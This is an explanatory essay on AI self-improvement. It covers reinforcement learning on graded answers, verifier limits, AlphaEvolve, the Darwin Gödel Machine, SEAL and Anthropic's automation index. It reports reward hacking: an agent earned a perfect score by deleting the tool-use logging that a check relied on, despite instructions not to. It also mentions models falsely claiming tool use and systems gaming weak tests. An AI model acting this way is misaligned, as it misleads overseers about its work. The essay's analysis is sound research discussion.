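| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

By the end of training, the model was about four times as likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but it could solve slightly fewer problems overall. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and in programming and visual problems. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, one starting model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

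They concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise the success rate at every number of attempts they tested. The network could therefore have learned more than it did from training on its own answers.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that the starting model had reached many of its right answers by faulty reasoning. They counted a right answer only if another language model judged the reasoning correct too. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights stayed ahead of its starting model on AIME 2024 and 2025 for up to 1,024 attempts. It showed no improvement on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems.

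This is a good objection to the mathematical results, though it depends on an automated judge and a single pair of models. It doesn't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests and guessing almost never works. Yue and colleagues had also checked some of the reasoning by hand, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 very hard problems that the starting model had solved in one school-level set.

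Wu and colleagues counted the questions that each model started or stopped solving after training. Across 3,404 questions, one trained model solved 48 that its starting model never had, but no longer solved 175 others. Larger models lost less, although every comparison still showed a net loss. They also point out that language models normally give every possible text some probability above zero, so the starting model could in principle produce any correct answer. "New ability" therefore has to mean that training raised the chance of success from negligible to useful, and what counts as negligible depends on how many attempts someone can make.

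The usual training method makes the hardest problems especially difficult to learn from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the method compares each answer with the rest of its group:

signal = (answer's reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

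If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct answer gets a signal of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every signal is zero. The model therefore learns nothing from problems it fails on all eight attempts, even though learning to solve them would extend what it can do.

Cai and colleagues gave a model worked solutions from a teacher for about 20 problems near its limit, then used ordinary self-training, and repeated the process three times. Success within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while self-training alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The method expanded the range of problems the models could solve, but it needed a little outside help.

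In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled what a small model knew beforehand. They invented an arithmetic with eleven relabelled numbers. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. They taught the model to work forwards, backwards or both ways on short problems, and then had it train on longer ones. Models that knew only one method levelled off at about 60% (forwards) or 50% (backwards). Models that knew both reached at least 95%, mainly by learning which method suited which problem. They also got better at carrying out the methods, but no new method appeared.

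But better execution may be enough to produce something new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes a model more reliable at small steps it can already do, and that these steps combine into solutions it could not produce before. For example, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will solve a ten-step problem only about 0.6% of the time. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, without teaching it any new steps, it will solve the problem about 60% of the time.

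Results on combining skills are mixed. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69.4% after this training and 40.3% after training on single problems. *OMEGA* (2025) found that training on separate skills often didn't carry over to problems that combined them, and that accuracy mostly stayed near zero when a problem needed a new strategy.

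Yue and colleagues suggested that models might learn more from longer interaction with an environment. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports results consistent with this. On tasks with many steps, such as finding a route in a grid game or revising code over several rounds, trained models kept their lead as the number of attempts grew.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the findings by proposing a two-stage account in which training can both shrink and expand what a model can do. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, puts more weight on the model's existing ability. Training mainly makes a model more reliable at tasks it already succeeds at, but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. This fits most of the numbers. Self-training seems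 able to add ability, but less often than rising one-attempt scores suggest. The experiments used models of up to about 32 billion weights, so they are weak evidence about longer training of much larger ones.

### Checking answers and producing them

Self-training works at all because checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could try dividing it by each prime number in order. That takes 22 failed divisions before reaching 83, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Most computer scientists believe that for many kinds of problem this gap grows enormously as the problems get larger, although nobody has proved it.

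Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and a checker accepts correct answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

pa ÷ (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct. If a checker accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, only 30% of the accepted answers are correct, so training on them teaches the model nothing about correctness. If the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, 79% of the accepted answers are correct, and training on them can raise the model's accuracy. If none of the model's answers are correct, no checker helps, which is the problem Cai and colleagues encountered with groups of failed answers.

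The checker's advantage often comes from people. For mathematics problems, the program usually compares the model's final answer with a known one, and for code it runs tests that someone wrote. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) notes that this kind of training is limited to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming. A model that writes business plans has no such program to mark them. It could judge its own plans, but this would help only where it is better at recognizing a good plan than at writing one.

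Even an accurate answer key checks only the answer, not the reasoning behind it. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a correct answer and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. Wen and colleagues show that, on average, the reward favours sound reasoning in proportion to α − β. If the two are equal, the reward favours neither kind of reasoning, and if β is larger, training makes the reasoning worse. When they repeated one training run, after 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time. A substantial share of those correct answers still rested on faulty reasoning, so the score overstated the model's competence.

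The score can even rise while ability falls, so a higher score alone does not show that a model has improved. Suppose the checker is a language model that favours confident prose, and that wrong answers tend to sound more confident. It accepts 50% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. A model that is right 30% of the time then has 57% of its answers accepted. If training makes it more confident and less accurate, so that it is right only 10% of the time, the acceptance rate rises to 59%.

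Gong and colleagues distinguish a fixed but biased evaluator, which picks the wrong changes, from evaluator drift, in which the criteria themselves change. Drift is a risk when a model judges its own output and training changes both the output and the judging. If developers revise a judge using answers that the same judge selected, they may reinforce its blind spots each round. The robot review's definitions avoid some of these problems by requiring a test kept separate from training. Gong and colleagues also call for independent testing of the changes a system accepts.

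## Improving the training process and improving the intelligence it produces

Improving a training process does not improve the models that have already been trained. Suppose a training process T₁ produces a model M₁, and M₁ then designs an improved process, T₂. M₁ keeps its old weights, and someone has to run T₂, and pay for the run, to produce a better model.

Even then the new model may be no more capable. The robot review judges a procedure by the score it achieves on a fixed budget, but a training process can also improve by getting cheaper. If c(T) is the cost of running a process and J(T) is the score of the model that comes out, this means

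c(T₂) < c(T₁) while J(T₂) = J(T₁)

Making the training process cheaper does not change how capable the resulting models are. The developer can separately decide to spend the savings on something that does make them more capable, such as a longer training run.

Developers sometimes load M₁'s weights and continue training with T₂ instead of starting again from random weights. This usually costs much less, and many people would say that M₁ itself has then improved. The gain still comes during the training run, not when M₁ writes the new code.

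### What a small speedup is worth

Suppose a training run takes 100 days, and one piece of code accounts for 5% of that time, or five days. A model rewrites the code so that it runs 1.23 times as fast. The five days shrink to about 4.07, and the whole run takes 99.07 days. In general, if code that takes a share f of the time becomes s times as fast, the run gets shorter by

f × (1 − 1/s)

Here the run gets about 0.9% shorter, since 0.05 × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.009. Even if the code took no time, the run would get only 5% shorter, because the other 95 days don't change. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

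The simplest way to use the saving is to finish training early. The new code does the same arithmetic as the old, so the developer gets the same model about 22 hours sooner. If the run costs $100 million, this saves roughly $900,000, which is a good reason to use the new code but doesn't make the model more intelligent.

Alternatively, the developer can keep training for the full 100 days, which gives about 1% more training. A language model's loss tends to fall slowly and predictably as the amount of computation, C, goes up. A common approximation is

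loss = k × C^(−a)

where k and a are constants that researchers measure. With an illustrative value of 0.05 for a, 1% more computation multiplies the loss by 1.01^(−0.05), or 0.9995. A loss of 2.000 falls to 1.999. Ten times as much computation would lower it by about 11%, and halving it would take about a million times as much.

The developer can also use the saving to run more experiments. A laboratory with enough chips for 1,000 small test runs could run about nine more. If one test in a hundred turns up something useful, the nine extra tests have roughly a 9% chance of doing so, and occasionally they will lead to a discovery worth far more than 22 hours.

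Such a discovery might be a learning algorithm that needs only half the data to reach the same result. If each piece of data takes the same amount of computation as before, the training run takes half as long. Training on all the data instead would improve the result about as much as doubling the computation would have with the old algorithm.

| | Old process | Code runs 1.23 times as fast | Algorithm needs half the data |
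|---|---|---|---|
| Time to train the same model | 100 days | 99.07 days | 50 days |
| Data needed for the same model | All | All | Half |
| Loss after a 100-day run | 2.000 | 1.999 | 1.932 |
| Test runs for the same budget | 1,000 | 1,009 | 2,000 |

The algorithm lowers the loss about 70 times as much as the faster code does. The gap is even wider where data are scarce, as with robot demonstrations or records of a rare disease, because faster code can't supply missing examples.

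A more efficient learning algorithm doesn't necessarily make the finished model a faster learner. The algorithm stops running when training ends, so a model that has to learn an unfamiliar game during a conversation relies on its fixed weights. It might need 40 rounds of practice even if its developers trained it efficiently. A slow process can also produce a fast learner. Natural selection is extremely slow, but it produced brains that can learn a rule from a couple of examples.

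### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training code

The figures in this example are close to those of a real case. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses Google's Gemini language models to search for better computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the search in *AlphaEvolve*. The scaffold takes earlier programs and their scores from a database and puts them into a prompt. Gemini proposes changes to the code. An automatic evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the result goes into the database for later prompts. The database keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

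Google Cloud, which offers AlphaEvolve to businesses, says this cycle repeats "recursively". Each round changes the program under study, but not Gemini's weights.

One of the programs that AlphaEvolve worked on multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers. Training Gemini depends heavily on this program. A chip can't fit a very large multiplication in its fastest memory, so the program splits the job into tiles. Small tiles waste time moving data, and tiles that are too large don't fit. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and what else the chip is doing at the time. Engineers used to search for good sizes again whenever the shapes changed, or write a general rule by hand.

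AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for choosing tile sizes. Novikov and colleagues collected the matrix shapes that real users of the program needed, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to work on, and kept the other half for testing. They scored each proposed rule by its running time on Google's own chips. The search could change only the tile sizes, not the arithmetic, so a bad proposal would be slow but couldn't give wrong answers.

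The resulting rule made the program 23% faster on average than the rule that experts had written, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. If "23% faster" means 1.23 times the speed, Amdahl's law puts the program's share of training time at 0.01 ÷ (1 − 1/1.23), or about 5%. The two figures are therefore consistent, although both are the company's own. The search took days. Engineers had needed several months according to Novikov and colleagues, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The saving in engineers' time may matter more than the 1%, since each new generation of chips needs new tile sizes.

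Novikov and colleagues present this as a case in which Gemini "optimizes its own training process". The word "own" fits the Gemini line of models, but the tile sizes did not improve the particular models that proposed them. If Google's developers changed nothing else, they would get the same next Gemini model slightly sooner.

Some of AlphaEvolve's other results save computation outside training. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve also sped up a central step in running one large model by 32%. This makes a model already in use faster without retraining it or changing its answers. The discovery that attracted most attention was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. The 1% saving came from the tile sizes, not from this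 discovery.

Novikov and colleagues describe the gains so far as "moderate" and say the feedback from one version of AlphaEvolve to the next takes months. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the company's next chips. It had taken two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The 2026 update gives no newer figure for Gemini's training time.

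Google DeepMind reports larger speedups from AlphaEvolve elsewhere. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and also improved the model's quality, though Google DeepMind doesn't say by how much. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, trained and ran its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. The 1% at Google is smaller partly because it comes from speeding up one program that takes about a twentieth of the training run, while Klarna's figure covers the training of a whole model. Google's engineers had also spent years tuning Gemini's training code, so there was probably less for AlphaEvolve to improve.

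### Why a 52-fold speedup means less than it seems

Anthropic's training-code task produces much higher figures, which rose from about threefold to about 52-fold in a year.

Every Claude model starts from the same code, so these speedups don't build on one another. Their size also depends on how much of the chip's maximum speed the starting code uses. Code that uses 1% can become at most 100 times faster. If Claude left the amount of arithmetic unchanged, a 52-fold speedup implies that the starting code used less than 2%. Developers of large models commonly report using around 40%, which leaves room for a speedup of at most 2.5-fold without reducing the arithmetic.

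The task also lets Claude rewrite the whole program. In a real training run, a model might be able to change only one part that takes 5% of the time. A 52-fold speedup of that part would shorten the run by 4.9%, compared with 0.9% for the 1.23-fold speedup. The rewritten program has to pass the same correctness checks as before, so the task measures how well Claude can speed up training. It doesn't test whether Claude can make the trained model better.

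Anthropic therefore advises against relying on the multiple itself and considers it more informative to compare models with each other and with a skilled person. That comparison shows a steep rise in one kind of engineering skill. The researcher's fourfold speedup is less useful as an upper limit, because it doesn't show how much an expert could speed up the code in a month.

In another experiment, Anthropic's agents tried to raise the quality of a model. They worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The floor was the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling was what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. A method scores

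(result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week. Claude-powered agents closed 97% of it, after 800 hours of work in total and about $18,000 of computation. On a test with a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, the researchers' method would bring the strong model to 64.6% and the agents' method would bring it to 79.4%.

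This is a real change in what training produces, although the comparison in hours favours the agents, since two people working for a week put in about 80 hours. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The ceiling was the level the strong model could already reach when trained on correct answers, so the agents found a better way to train with poor supervision, not a way to train a model beyond that level.

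Before anyone could develop a learning algorithm that halves the need for data, someone would probably have to decide that the idea was worth trying. Anthropic tested a small part of this skill of choosing what to try, using 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, acting as judge, saw how the session ended and compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 moments when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

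Anthropic replies that AI development may not depend much on brilliant ideas. It says that ideas like the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, come years apart. In between, developers make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it, work that Claude does well. That may be right, but Amdahl's law then applies to the laboratory. If choosing experiments and checking results take up 20% of a project and humans still do both, the project can go at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. Anthropic already has this problem, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

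### Yudkowsky's levels

In blog posts from 2008, Yudkowsky drew a related distinction between what a mind knows and what built the mind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts. The table gives three of his levels for people and the nearest equivalents in a neural network.

| Level | In people | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| The process that builds the cognition | Natural selection | The training process |
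| The cognition that uses knowledge | The brain's circuitry | The architecture and weights |
| Knowledge | Physics, engineering, how to build a bridge | Mostly the same weights, plus text in prompts and saved notes |

Yudkowsky also set apart knowledge about how to find things out, such as the scientific method. People have improved both kinds of knowledge enormously, but they have barely changed the other two levels. A physics student today knows things Newton didn't, but learns them with much the same kind of brain.

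He thought that people underrate the brain's circuitry because they can't see it at work. They notice what they know and how they reason, but not the mechanism that stores a memory or recognizes a face. They also can't easily tell what difference better circuitry would make, because human brains are so similar that, he wrote, you have to look at a chimpanzee to find a really different one.

On this account, an AI system that could rewrite its own cognition would be doing something new, because the results of its thinking would change the machinery that does the thinking. Newton's results never did that. Yudkowsky didn't claim that this always leads to rapid progress. One of his examples was an optimizing compiler, a program that translates readable code into instructions for a chip and looks for versions that run quickly. Because a compiler is itself a program, it can translate its own code.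 It then runs faster, perhaps by 50%, but repeating the process gives no further improvement.

A compiler that translates its own code can produce a faster copy of itself, but the improvement stops there because the copy uses the same methods. If it translates its code a second time, the output is identical. Similarly, the tile sizes AlphaEvolve found made a step in Gemini's training faster without making Gemini any better at choosing tile sizes. Eurisko, an early AI program that could revise its own rules of thumb, got a little further. According to Yudkowsky, some of its revised rules worked better and led to a few more revisions before the process stopped.

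Hanson doubted that these levels were the right way to divide the subject. He replied that growth had opened up new ways of growing before, and that the question was how closely an AI changing its own architecture would resemble those cases. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people should use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson saw little sign that the tools had made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

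Yudkowsky answered in the post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that a mouse helps people handle what they know but doesn't change their brains, so his theory doesn't predict a sudden takeoff from better office tools. That makes the example weaker evidence against him than it first appears, but it doesn't support him either, because nobody has been able to give a team like Engelbart's better brains and see what happens.

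### Retraining as the route to better cognition

In an ordinary program, knowledge and cognition can be in separate places. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that invents a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses the old algorithm itself, it can swap in the new one and keep its memories. In a neural network, the same weights hold facts about gravity and the ability to reason about falling objects, so there is no separate reasoning routine to replace.

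Sceptics about seed AI conclude that the distinction between improving the training process and improving the intelligence it produces matters little in practice in deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks. A large model's cognition comes from training, and even good tools for inspecting the weights might not show how to improve them by hand. On this view, the only effective way for an AI system to improve a model's cognition is the one human developers use, which is to change the data, the objective or the learning algorithm and train again.

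The same sceptics expect the cycle to be slow because, much as Lermen argued, each round needs a new training run. For a large model, that run can also cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

The sceptics are largely right about how developers get better cognition, but not every improvement to the training process improves the intelligence it produces. Fifty separate savings of 1%, each like the one from AlphaEvolve's tile sizes, would together shorten a training run by about 40%, which would be very valuable commercially. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05, though, using all the saved time for extra training would lower the loss by only about 2.5%. A company could truthfully report that AI had improved its training process in fifty ways even if its models were barely better.

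The delay between the two kinds of improvement also gives people time to inspect the new process or stop the run. While M₂ is in training, M₁ goes on working with its old abilities. People would have less time if M₁ could improve its own cognition directly.

### Retraining on more data, and what has changed since 2016

Cegłowski had made a similar point in 2016, in what he called the argument from actual AI. He said the field's successes came from training fairly simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, not from programs that repeatedly improved themselves. The trained networks were hard to understand, and he saw no way to keep tweaking them to make them better, short of retraining them on even more data.

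Much of this still holds. Networks remain hard to understand, developers still rely on training, and the amount of data and computation has grown enormously. But he understated the role of new algorithms. The Transformer appeared in 2017, a year after he wrote, and nearly all large language models now use it. Part of its value was that it made training on far more data practical, which supports his account in one respect.

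Some systems also improved by producing their own training data. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind still had to train the network but didn't have to collect more examples. Go suits this method unusually well because its rules determine who has won.

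Reinforcement learning on graded answers brought something similar to language models. Yue and colleagues made a model much more reliable by training it repeatedly on the same problems, without using more human text.

Developers also found a way to get better answers from a model after training. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and can correct mistakes or switch to another approach along the way. This takes more computation per question but doesn't change the weights. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its reasoning model o1 solved 74% of the problems in a set of competition mathematics exams with one attempt at each problem, compared with 12% for its earlier GPT-4o. When o1 made 64 attempts at each problem and the most common answer counted, it solved 83%.

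The rise from 12% to 74% reflects both training and run-time computation, because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length. The rise from 74% to 83% came from run-time computation alone, since the weights stayed the same. A neural network's performance can therefore improve without retraining, although the extra attempts must be repeated for every new question.

AlphaEvolve partly works this way too. When Novikov and colleagues had Gemini start from the original program each time instead of building on the best programs found so far, the same amount of computation produced worse results on both mathematical problems they tried. Using only a small language model also produced worse results on one of those problems. So the search at run time and the quality of the underlying model both contributed.

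Many of the gains since 2016 are hard to assign to a single cause. Anthropic cites measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, of how long a software task can be, in the time it takes a person, before a model fails half the time. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours two years later. Over the same period, developers used more computation, more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better scaffolds, and the measurements don't show how much each contributed.

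Developers can also train a gain made at run time into a model's weights. Suppose a model finds a good solution to a type of problem once in a hundred attempts. With a hundred attempts and a reliable evaluator, it will find at least one 63% of the time. Developers can save these solutions and train the next model on them, so that it succeeds more often on the first attempt. If the new model then runs the same search, it may find solutions that the old one almost never reached.

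Novikov and colleagues call this a natural next step for AlphaEvolve and expect that it would probably also improve AlphaEvolve's next version. It would connect Gemini's work to Gemini's abilities much more directly than faster matrix multiplication does, because the results would change what later models learn, not just how quickly they learn. The main limit is that somebody has to be able to write an automatic evaluator, as with training on graded answers. In the natural sciences, researchers can simulate or automate only some of the experiments they need.

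## What today's self-improving systems change

AlphaEvolve mostly improves programs that other systems run. Other researchers have applied the same kind of search, or training on graded output, to parts of the self-improving system itself. Useful points of comparison are what each system changes, who or what grades the change, whether the changed part also makes later changes, whether the gain lasts, and what stays fixed.

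### An agent that edits its own scaffold

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a programming agent that rewrites its own code. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for most changes to a real AI system, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks instead.

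The system started with a single agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round begins when the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked and agents with many offspring are less likely, but every agent has some chance.

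The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a feature that might help, and writes that feature into a copy of its code. The copy is a new agent, which first takes a ten-task test. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and takes longer tests. The parent stays in the archive unchanged.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a second experiment, on a set of multi-language programming exercises called Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Some shrinkage is normal, because choosing the best of 80 agents by their scores on 50 tasks partly selects for luck. The SWE-bench figure may be a little too high for the same reason, since it comes from tasks that helped decide which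 agents became parents.

A human engineer might have added most of the new features. The original editing tool could only handle whole files, while the new version could show selected lines and replace short pieces of text. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one.

These gains last because they are saved in code, and they carry over to other models. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% on SWE-bench in the first scaffold and 59.5% in the best evolved one. OpenAI's o3-mini improved much less, from 23.0% to 33.0%.

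An agent's changes to its own code can also alter how it makes later changes, because it uses the same editing tool on its own code as on a test problem. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this mattered by running a version in which the first agent made all the changes to later agents. Scores rose in the early rounds, but the gains soon tapered off. This is the fixed-improver control called for in the robot review, and the result suggests that improving the improver helped, though it doesn't meet the review's full test for recursion.

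The archive also mattered. A version that always built on its latest agent did worse, because one bad edit made every later edit harder. In the main SWE-bench run, scores twice fell from parent to child along the line leading to the best agent, then recovered.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on programming tests will also be better at improving itself. This is plausible but not certain, because an agent might be good at fixing other people's bugs and still produce poor descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a follow-up called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by its clade (the agent and all its descendants). The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which adds tools to its scaffold while working on a problem. The running copy therefore benefits from its own change, which a parent in the Darwin Gödel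 Machine never does.

The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its model's weights, the tests, or the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. A 2026 successor, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure for modifying the agent, and it improved in more than one domain, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The fixed weights are probably the more serious limit. Zhang and colleagues say the Darwin Gödel Machine is limited by what its underlying model can do, and still fell short of the best proprietary agents after a run of about two weeks. They suggest letting it rewrite its own training script as a next step, but left this out because training a large model costs so much.

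One of their side experiments also shows why the tests have to be out of the agent's reach. Language models sometimes claim to have used a tool when they haven't, and Zhang and colleagues asked the system to reduce these false claims. Their checking code looked for markers that the agent's software wrote whenever it used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The checking code was intact, but it depended on a record that the agent could edit.

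### A model that writes its own training material

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL, a system that changes a model's weights but not its scaffold. In one experiment, a model had to learn a short passage well enough to answer questions about it without seeing it again. The model first writes a "self-edit" containing its own training material, rather than training on the passage alone. If the passage gives the year a bridge was built, for example, the material might state the bridge's age. The self-edit can also specify settings such as the size of each weight adjustment.

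A standard learning algorithm then trains a copy of the model on this material, and the copy answers the questions. The system repeats this with many self-edits, keeps the ones that led to good answers, and trains the model to write more like them. The model therefore learns both the contents of particular passages and how to write useful training material.

| Training material | Questions answered correctly |
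|---|---|
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and notes by the untrained model | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and notes by the model after SEAL training | 47.0% |

Writing notes without any practice accounts for 6.2 points of the gain, and learning to write better ones accounts for another 7.3. In the second part, the system is getting better at making improvements. But the model uses this skill to absorb passages, and knowing more about bridges or medieval history doesn't help it write better notes. An outer training loop designed by people improves its note-writing, using questions that people wrote.

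The gains also don't last very well. When SEAL learned several passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones declined because each update changed weights that stored older material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The Darwin Gödel Machine can avoid this by keeping old code, but a model that continually retrains the same weights has to preserve its earlier learning.

A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), points out how much SEAL leaves fixed. A self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data, rewrites the scaffold or changes how the model runs. But both studies let a self-edit specify only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then uses to update the weights. SEAL also gives the model a fixed template for writing its edits. These restrictions keep the experiments manageable, since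 the range of possible edits is vast and most would be hard to evaluate.

Another 2026 system, A-Evolve-Training, chooses among whole training approaches and uses the results to plan its next experiments. Over four cycles, it slightly raised the benchmark scores of a model with 30 billion weights, according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, which draws on a Live Science article. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology, is not convinced that such experiments lead towards full recursive self-improvement, because systems have improved through feedback for decades. He thinks it is far harder to build an AI that conducts research, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world. According to the preprint behind the article, an AI might also raise its scores by exploiting weak tests or selecting favourable results,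 which would make a slight gain hard to interpret.

### A model that sets its own problems

Training on graded answers normally needs a supply of problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model both invents and solves the problems, which are all about short computer programs. The model may have to work out a program's output from its input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. For instance, if a program doubles a number and adds 3, the model might have to find the input that gives 13, which is 5.

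An ordinary Python interpreter, the software that runs code in the Python language, checks each proposed problem. It runs the program to find the correct output and rejects code that crashes, does something unsafe or gives different results on different runs. The model then tries the problem several times. Its reward for setting the problem is

reward = 1 − average success rate

except that a problem it never solves earns nothing. If the model succeeds on two attempts out of eight, the reward is 0.75. If it succeeds on seven, the reward is only 0.125. The rule favours problems that are hard but still possible, because those are the ones it can learn most from.

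A programming model with 7 billion weights improved by about 5 percentage points on programming benchmarks and 15 on mathematics, even though all the problems it made for itself were about code. The average gain over both subjects rose with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion weights to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The models had one attempt per problem, so these scores don't show whether the models acquired new abilities or became more reliable at using old ones.

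The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training. The starting model had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code, and people wrote the reward rule, the learning algorithm and the three types of problem. The model uses the same weights to set and solve problems, so getting better at solving them could in principle also make it better at setting them, which would speed up its learning. But when the researchers trained the model only to solve problems, it did only slightly worse. Most of the gain seems to come from practising on problems with reliable answers, and little from getting better at inventing them.

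*R-Zero* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) also trains a model on problems set by an AI, but it has no interpreter to check the answers. For training, it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. As the problems got harder over three rounds, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. The Python interpreter avoids this decline because it doesn't become less accurate as the model improves, but it can only check problems about code.

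A system can get a wider range of tasks by taking them from people. *ScienceBuddy* (Yang, 2026) describes a research assistant that turns scientists' requests and feedback into training tasks and criteria for grading them. The assistant also combines the two kinds of change that the Darwin Gödel Machine and SEAL make separately. An inner loop improves the scaffold while the model stays fixed, and an outer loop then trains the model inside the improved scaffold. The retrained model may make further improvements to the scaffold possible. So far the evidence consists of case studies in four families of scientific tasks.

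### Anthropic's and OpenAI's measurements of their own research

A laboratory can change every part of an AI system, including the weights, the learning algorithm and the tests. If the laboratory counts as the self, the main question is how much of that work its AI systems do. In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a measure of this, the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI does the work with no human in the loop).

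The published figures depend most on the boundary between the third and fourth levels. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, where an AI would have to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

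To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model assigned the level, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Two models from the same series may make the same mistakes, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first. If both tend to miss the small corrections that engineers make during a task, the index will be too high.

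Counting by levels also accounts for part of the steep rise. Suppose that Claude needed a correction every hour on most programming tasks in February, and every three hours in August. This useful but moderate gain could move a large share of the work from AL3 to AL4 at once. The 26% measures how work is organised, not how much of the progress Claude produces.

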